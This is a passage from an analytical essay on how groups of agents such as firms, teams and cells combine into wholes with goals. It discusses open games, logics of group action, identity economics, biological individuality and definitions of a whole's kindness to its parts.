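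Garrabrant and colleagues leave probabilities to future work and expect utilities to be easier to add. This is plausible for a single agent, since the entries in their driver's table are already numbers for how much she likes each result. Adding utilities is harder for a team. Suppose the head of sales wants the launch and the head of finance doesn't. We could write the launch as (1, 0) and no launch as (0, 1), with the sales head's utility first, and the tensor product would preserve these pairs. But the team needs something like Harsanyi's weights to turn the pairs into a single ranking of its four options.

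Beliefs create another problem. The head of sales may assign a probability to finance signing. When the two become a team, the signature becomes part of the team's own choice instead of part of the environment. Only their beliefs about the world outside the team carry over, and these may conflict. So Kulveit is right, and adding probabilities and utilities to each member's frame would bring back the problem of how to combine them.

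### Open games

*Compositional Game Theory* (Ghani, Hedges and colleagues, 2016) presents a formalism in which the parts have goals. The parts are open games, which are pieces of a game that can connect to other pieces. Each open game has a set of strategies and a play function, which turns a strategy and an observation into a move. It also has a "coplay" function, which passes results back to whoever moved earlier. For example, if someone gives a friend money to buy champagne, the coplay function returns the bottle to the person who gave the money.

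The last component is a rule that determines which strategies are best responses in a given context. A context consists of what has already happened and the payoff that each possible move would bring. The players in the open game need only this summary of the rest of the world, however complicated that world is.

The simplest open game with a choice in it is one decision by one agent. We can join two decisions side by side, so the agents move at the same time, or in sequence, so the second agent sees what the first did. Suppose the chief executive sets a small or large budget for scooters, and the head of engineering builds them or stalls. The table gives the chief executive's payoff first.

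| | Engineering builds | Engineering stalls |
|---|---|---|
| **Small budget** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Large budget** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

If we join the decisions side by side, the only equilibrium is a small budget and a finished scooter. The head of engineering always does better by building, and if he builds, the chief executive does better with a small budget.

If we join them in sequence, the head of engineering needs a plan for each budget. The earlier result is still possible, but so is another. Suppose he plans to build with a large budget and stall with a small one. The chief executive then gets 2 from a large budget and 0 from a small one, so she sets a large budget. The head of engineering builds, which is his best response. Stalling with a small budget would hurt him, but he never has to do it. Ghani and colleagues' rule for joining games in sequence accepts this equilibrium because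 it checks his response only to the budget he actually gets. The stricter standard of subgame perfect equilibrium would exclude it.

Either way of joining open games produces another open game, with its own strategies and best responses, so we can join it to further games. A two-player game and a three-player game make a five-player game, and the order of grouping changes only how we list the strategies. Open games therefore satisfy the composition requirement. They also do well on the conflict requirement because they can represent threats.

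### Equilibria and preferences

The joined object is a game, though, and a game has no ranking of results beyond those of its players. When the budget decision comes first, the company has one equilibrium that the chief executive prefers and another that the head of engineering prefers. Nothing in the open game identifies either one as the company's goal.

A single equilibrium can be an even worse guide to what a group wants. Suppose the heads of sales and engineering are competing for money, and each can submit an honest or a padded estimate. If both are honest, each gets 2. If both pad, each gets 1. If only one pads, that one gets 3 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Padding is better for each head whatever the other does, so both pad. Treating this equilibrium as the pair's preference would violate the Pareto condition, because the pair would prefer two padded estimates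 to two honest ones even though both members prefer the reverse.

Ghani and colleagues use the prisoner's dilemma to explain why two utility maximisers may not combine into one, since a single agent making both choices would choose honesty. They also point out that their theory, oddly, equates the prisoner's dilemma with a game in which a single player picks a number from 1 to 4 and receives that amount. To keep the mathematics simple, they treat two complete games as the same if their strategies and best responses match one to one. Both of these games have four possible combinations of strategies, one of which is always the best response. A more elaborate version of the theory avoids this problem, but the example shows that best responses alone are not enough to determine whether a system is one agent or two.

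Later work on open games belongs to categorical cybernetics, which also covers deep learning and Bayesian inference, according to *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* (2024). One of the field's tools is the selection function, which takes the outcome of each possible choice and returns the acceptable choices. It can select the choices with the highest payoff, for example, or those that match someone else's choice. *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (2021) joins agents described by selection functions using an operation called the Nash product, which models players who choose without communicating.

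The Nash product comes closer to giving a group a goal, because the result is again a standard for which choices are acceptable. But it accepts a combination of choices only when each member's choice is acceptable to that member, given what the others do. For the two heads, the only acceptable combination is still for both to pad. Open games can at least represent members with different information. *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (2023) notes that researchers have extended them to Bayesian games, in which players are uncertain about their situation. This extension helps represent the members' beliefs but doesn't give the group beliefs of its own.

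### Logics of group ability and action

Logicians have studied groups by defining operators for what a group can do and what it actually does. In coalition logic, which Marc Pauly developed in the early 2000s, [*C*]φ means that the members of *C* have a joint choice that guarantees φ whatever everyone else does. When the scooter launch needs two signatures, the heads of sales and finance can guarantee it together but not alone, though either can prevent it. We can check such claims in a Cartesian frame by looking for a row in which every entry makes φ true.

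"Seeing to it that" logics, or stit logics, describe what agents actually do. Roughly, a group sees to it that φ if its members' combined choices guarantee φ, and many versions also require that φ could otherwise have been false.

Troquard (2025), in *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency*, thinks that these and related logics handle larger groups badly. In some, if a group brings something about, so does every larger group that includes it. If two robbers empty a safe, so do the two robbers and a passer-by. In others, a larger group that includes the first never brings about the same thing, so the two groups can never both be responsible. Troquard instead looks at who helps whom.

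The logic has one operator, *E*, for bringing something about and another, *A*, for trying to. Agent *i* successfully assists agent *j* to achieve φ when

*E*ᵢ(*A*ⱼφ → φ) and *A*ⱼφ

are both true. In other words, *i* brings it about that φ happens if *j* tries to achieve it, and *j* does try. A cohesion network is a diagram with arrows from some parts of a group to others, which together must include every member. The group brings about φ if there is a permitted network in which every arrow represents successful assistance.

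Troquard's main example is three people lifting a piano. The only permitted network has each person helping the other two. The group therefore lifts the piano if and only if all three try to lift it and each brings it about that, if the other two try, the piano goes up. On a natural reading, this excludes a third person who joins two others strong enough to lift it without him, because he makes no difference.

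The logic can also show where an attempt fails. In the *Peanuts* comic strip, Lucy holds a football for Charlie Brown to kick and usually pulls it away at the last moment. Charlie tries, but Lucy doesn't bring it about that if he tries, he kicks the ball, so she doesn't assist him. In a strip from 1952, the kick fails because she holds the ball too tightly. The same formula describes both cases, although she seems to want him to miss in the first but not in the second.

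### From what a group does to what it wants

We can infer very little about what a group wants from what it can do. For example, the heads of sales and finance can together guarantee either a launch or no launch, but they can't coherently want both. A group that can guarantee a launch can also guarantee "a launch or bankruptcy", but wanting a launch is no reason to want "a launch or bankruptcy".

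A group's actions are better evidence, because it can't do both. But stit logics also count side effects. If the launch is certain to ruin a small rival, the company may count as seeing to it that the rival fails, even if the company doesn't care whether it does. Troquard's logic is stricter because it requires somebody to be trying to achieve the result. It therefore handles the strangers and their coins correctly, whereas Kosoy's test credited them with a joint goal. Neither stranger is trying to produce the combination of heads and tails, so neither assists the other and they don't bring it about as a group.

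Even in Troquard's logic, a group can bring about something it isn't trying to achieve. A group tries to achieve φ only if every member does. Suppose the head of sales is trying to launch scooters, and the head of engineering, only to keep his job, makes sure that the launch will work if the head of sales tries. If the permitted networks include one with a single arrow from engineering to sales, the pair brings about the launch. But the pair isn't trying to, because the head of engineering isn't trying to launch anything.

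Of the rules in these formalisms, the rule for trying comes closest to a rule for a group's goals, and it is as demanding as giving each member a veto. Troquard concedes that it is arguably too simple and says that the logic would work with any other definition based on the members' own attempts. Majority rule is an obvious candidate, but it would bring back List and Pettit's problem, with contradictory aims instead of contradictory judgments.

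Some recent work on composition addresses other problems. *A Category Theoretic Approach to Approximate Game Theory* (2025) again uses selection functions and the Nash product. Waites (2026), in *A Typed Language for Agent Coordination*, discusses how category theory can help coordinate groups of language models, which can be done without deciding what the group's goals are.

These formalisms build groups without identifying their goals, but a theorist could use causal abstraction to test whether a group behaves like a single agent. The test could at least rule out bad guesses about the group's goal. For example, it would reject the guess that the heads of sales and engineering are maximising their total payoff, because a single agent with that goal would submit two honest estimates, and the two heads don't.

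## What groups and members want of each other

The bicycle company could stop its department heads from padding their cost estimates by auditing the estimates or by paying for accurate ones. It could also try to make the heads care more about the company, so that they no longer want to pad them. It would then have a goal about what its members want. A theory has to describe such goals to meet the cross-level requirement.

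Members have goals about the company too. Lewis-Martin (2022), in *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, argues that most of a group's members would never strike if their attitudes matched the group's. But a strike need not show a difference in aims, since workers may strike because they think management's plan will ruin a company that both sides want to save.

### What the cases require

A theorist who says that a company wants loyal employees has to include the employees' wishes among the outcomes that the company ranks. This is easy if the company has a utility function of its own. It is harder if the company's utility is the sum of its members' utilities, because changing what a member wants also changes the company's goal. When the department heads agreed about demand, the head of engineering valued entering the scooter market at −3.8, which brought the total down to 0.2. If a training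 course made him value entry at 2, as the others do, the total would rise to 6. It would still be 0.2 by his old utility function, and the formula doesn't determine which figure the company should use when it decides whether to buy the course.

Kulveit gives a cult as an example of a group that gains agency at its members' expense. In the AXRP interview he points out that the members approve of what they do and that their utility functions match the cult's, so comparing utilities would not reveal the problem. Describing it formally would require a measure of agency that is separate from satisfaction. The measure also can't treat agency as a fixed total divided between a group and its members, because Kulveit thinks a well-functioning family can give its members more power while having some agency of its own. A group can also fail in the opposite way, by losing so much agency to its members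 that it disintegrates.

A person can also suppress one of her drives or even, as Kulveit puts it, delete it. A weighted sum represents both cases the same way, by giving the drive a weight of zero. But a suppressed wish to sleep, unlike a deleted one, may return when the person gets tired. A theory would therefore have to record parts that exist but have no influence.

### When loyalty is worth paying for

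Akerlof and Kranton (2005), in *Identity and the Economics of Organizations*, model the first case as a firm that sets wages to maximise its expected revenue minus its expected wage bill. A worker chooses high or low effort. The firm can't see her choice, but revenue is more likely to be high if she works hard, so it pays her more when revenue is high.

The worker's utility is

*U* = ln *y* − *e* + *I* − *t* × |*E* − *e*|,

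where *y* is her income, *e* is her effort and *I* is what she gains or loses just from thinking of herself as a certain kind of person. *E* is the effort that such a person ideally makes, and *t* is how much it bothers her to depart from it. An insider identifies with the firm, so her ideal is high effort. An outsider's ideal is to do as little as possible. The logarithm means that an extra pound matters less to her the more she earns, which also makes her dislike uncertain pay.

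Suppose her disutility from effort is 0.2 for high effort and zero for low effort, *t* is 0.5, and *I* is zero for everyone. High effort gives an even chance of high revenue, while low effort always gives low revenue. She could earn £30,000 in an undemanding job elsewhere. The table shows the cheapest wages that would make her take the job and work hard.

| | Wage if revenue is high | Wage if revenue is low | Average |
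|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | £54,664 | £30,000 | £42,332 |
| Insider | £40,496 | £33,155 | £36,825 |

Hard work lowers the outsider's utility by 0.3, because she dislikes both the effort and working hard for a firm she doesn't identify with. It lowers the insider's utility by only 0.2, and slacking would lower it by 0.1. The firm saves about £3,850 a year because the insider needs less compensation for her effort, and another £1,650 because she needs a smaller bonus and so less compensation for uncertain pay. A programme that turned outsiders into insiders at £20,000 per worker would pay for itself within four years, provided that the worker stays.

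Akerlof and Kranton expect firms to invest more in loyalty when effort is important but hard to observe, and when building loyalty costs little. Their main example is West Point, the American military academy, where new cadets have their hair cut off on the first day and repeat a salute until they get it exactly right. Officers' pay also varies less with rank than executives' pay does, as the model predicts if identity replaces bonuses. Akerlof and Kranton note that the military may instead pay well at the bottom because it can't hire senior officers from outside and so has to attract future leaders early.

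Evidence from civilian work is harder to interpret. In a 1991 American survey, 82 per cent of employees disagreed with the statement that they had little loyalty to their organisation. People may choose employers whose values they already share, so this doesn't show that firms created the loyalty.

Workers can also be loyal to one another instead of to the firm. In a later version of the model, Akerlof and Kranton (2008) assume that a supervisor who reports on workers turns them into outsiders. Otherwise, they identify with their work group, whose ideal effort lies between the firm's and the outsider's. The firm may then do better by not watching them. At one wallboard factory, for example, a manager overlooked lateness and let workers borrow tools, and morale was good. His successor enforced the rules, and the workers became hostile and resisted his policies.

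### Why the firm is a different kind of object

The model meets part of the cross-level requirement, since the firm benefits from what its workers want and can pay to change their utility functions. It doesn't meet the same-type requirement, because the worker has an identity and an ideal, while the firm has only a profit to maximise. The worker can't change the firm's profit function. Her ideal concerns only her own effort, so she has no wishes about what the firm should become.

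In the model, the firm also isn't made up of its workers. Its goal is the same whether they are all insiders or all outsiders, and the model leaves out the managers who would choose the training programme, although they are employees with identities of their own. A theorist could make the two sides more alike by giving the firm an ideal too, such as a fair wage, and lowering its utility when it pays less, but she would still have to explain where the ideal came from. If it came from the members, the problem with the training programme would arise again.

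### How parts lose their independence

Biologists study a more drastic change, in which cells that once lived separately became parts of a body. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls part of this process "de-Darwinizing". According to Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, the ordinary cells of a body still reproduce and vary as a population, but compete with one another much less than their single-celled ancestors did. Whether a cell can leave descendants in the next generation depends mainly on whether it is in the germ line, which produces eggs and sperm, and hardly at all on the cell's own qualities. Cancer partly reverses this change because cells start competing again.

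Michod (2022) gives a separate germ line and the policing of cells as examples of the first true group functions. Both restrict what individual cells can achieve for themselves. An employer restricts its managers in a similar but much less complete way when it stops rewarding them for the size of their departments.

This suggests a way to describe the cult without relying on its members' approval. A theorist could measure how much a member's fortunes depend on her own qualities and choices rather than on the position the group gives her. Someone who hands over her wages and lives where the cult sends her would score low even if she were content. A soldier on duty might score low too, so the measure alone can't distinguish a cult from an army. It also extends Godfrey-Smith's idea further than he might like, since he is wary of describing evolution in terms of agents with agendas, which Dennett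 defends.

### A reason to leave parts some freedom

A whole that controls its parts too tightly may become less able to adapt. Bennett (2024), in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, proves a theorem about this for systems built in layers, such as cells, organs and organisms.

Bennett describes each layer by a finite list of conditions that may hold there. A policy is a set of these conditions that the layer commits to, and a completion is any consistent set that includes all of them. A policy with more completions is "weaker", meaning it leaves more open. The layer above can use only conditions that correspond to these completions.

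Suppose the engineering department commits only to making safe frames, and the other conditions on its list are that a frame is steel and that it is aluminium. The policy has three completions: a safe frame of unspecified material, a safe steel frame and a safe aluminium frame. The layer above therefore has at most three conditions and at most 2³ = 8 ways to select from them, including selecting none. If head office also insists on steel, only one completion is left, so the layer above has at most two selections.

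If the lower policy has *N* completions, the weakest policy that performs the higher layer's task correctly can have at most 2^*N* completions. Bennett measures the higher layer's adaptability as the number of completions this policy has, minus the number of outputs that count as correct.

The theorem assumes that the higher layer has no other source of conditions, that the lower layers have policies that perform their own tasks, and that every completion counts equally, so ten shades of paint count for as much as ten designs. Bennett concludes that a higher layer can become more adaptable only if the policy below becomes weaker. But the inequality requires this only when the higher layer is already at the limit, and the limit rises quickly. Ten completions in the lower layer allow up to 1,024 in the higher one, so in many systems something else will probably restrict adaptation first.

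Bennett's account of how a whole breaks up doesn't depend on this limit. He says parts have a collective policy if at least one policy works for all of them. Suppose sales could work with plan 1 or 2, and engineering with plan 2 or 3. Plan 2 works for both, so it is a collective policy. If head office forbids sales to use it, each department still has a plan that works, but they no longer share one. Bennett compares this to cancer, but only as an analogy. The example gives a company a reason to limit its rules, but that reason is its own survival, regardless of what the departments want.

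### Whether large groups only want to survive

*Notes on Compositional Agency* conjectures that survival is the chief goal of any large group that acts as an agent. It argues that more than about 1,000 people can't communicate enough to establish complex values that everyone knows they share. Instead, they settle on whatever each expects the others to settle on, most obviously keeping the group going roughly as it is. Small groups can avoid this. The notes mention Kongō Gumi, a Japanese firm that lasted almost 1,500 years and was a small family business for most of that time.

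This is only a conjecture, and the evidence for it is thin. One piece of evidence is that communist states, founded on principles opposed to nationalism, soon became nationalist because it made them stronger. But states that failed to adapt may have disappeared, in which case the survivors would seem to pursue survival even if nobody had chosen it as a goal. Another difficulty is that Lewis-Martin defines a group agent as a system whose processes actively sustain it, so every group agent would tend to preserve itself, whatever its size.

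The United States Army shows that a large group can spread complex values, contrary to the claim about communication. It has far more than 1,000 members, yet it teaches them a detailed code through years of training, ritual and discipline, without needing them all to discuss it. One West Point graduate who looked for civilian work after five years as an officer told an interviewer that companies talked to him only about money, but he cared about service. The army doesn't refute the rest of the conjecture, since loyal soldiers also help it survive. Refuting that part would require a case in which a large group had to choose between its code and its own existence.

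### Two definitions of kindness

Kulveit gives no formula for a whole's kindness to its parts. One possible definition is that no part is worse off, by its own utility function, than it would be outside the whole. Another is that each part keeps some control, meaning its own vote or choice can change at least one of the whole's decisions.

The definitions give different results for Akerlof and Kranton's insider. The firm pays her just enough to match the other job, so she is no worse off and the firm is kind by the first definition. It isn't kind by the second, because it sets the wages and designs the training before she makes any choice, and she can only accept or refuse. The results can also be reversed. When the head of sales threatened to vote for closing the engineering department, the head of engineering still had an even chance of deciding the matter, but he expected −1. If he could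 have got 0 by leaving, he had control but was worse off staying.

The first definition protects the worker's interests, but the firm meets it only because she can leave. In the AXRP interview, Kulveit says he thinks institutions treat people well largely because they need them, and that states rich in oil or diamonds tend to be less democratic because they need their citizens less. When his interviewer named Norway and Australia as exceptions, Kulveit answered that countries that had good institutions before they found their resources may develop differently. He fears that companies and states could come to need people less as AI systems take over their thinking.

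The second definition is easier to apply to a divided mind. A wish to sleep has no other mind to join, so we can't compare its treatment with an outside option, but we can still ask whether it ever affects when the person goes to bed. Even where the first definition applies, a group can be kind to an agent while harming one of that agent's subagents.

Both definitions have trouble with a whole that changes what its parts want. By the worker's old utility function, the insider's wages add 0.2 and hard work subtracts 0.3, so she ends up at −0.1, equivalent to a pay cut of nearly 10 per cent in the other job. But if the firm converted her and then gave her a vote, it would pass both tests by her new utility function, and so would a cult that did the same.

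A stricter rule would also require that the insider be no worse off by her old utility function. The firm could meet this rule by raising both of her wages by about 10.5 per cent, and would still save about £1,630 a year before paying for the training. But the rule would be too strict for a person who outgrows a childish wish, because the change is a loss by the standard of that wish.
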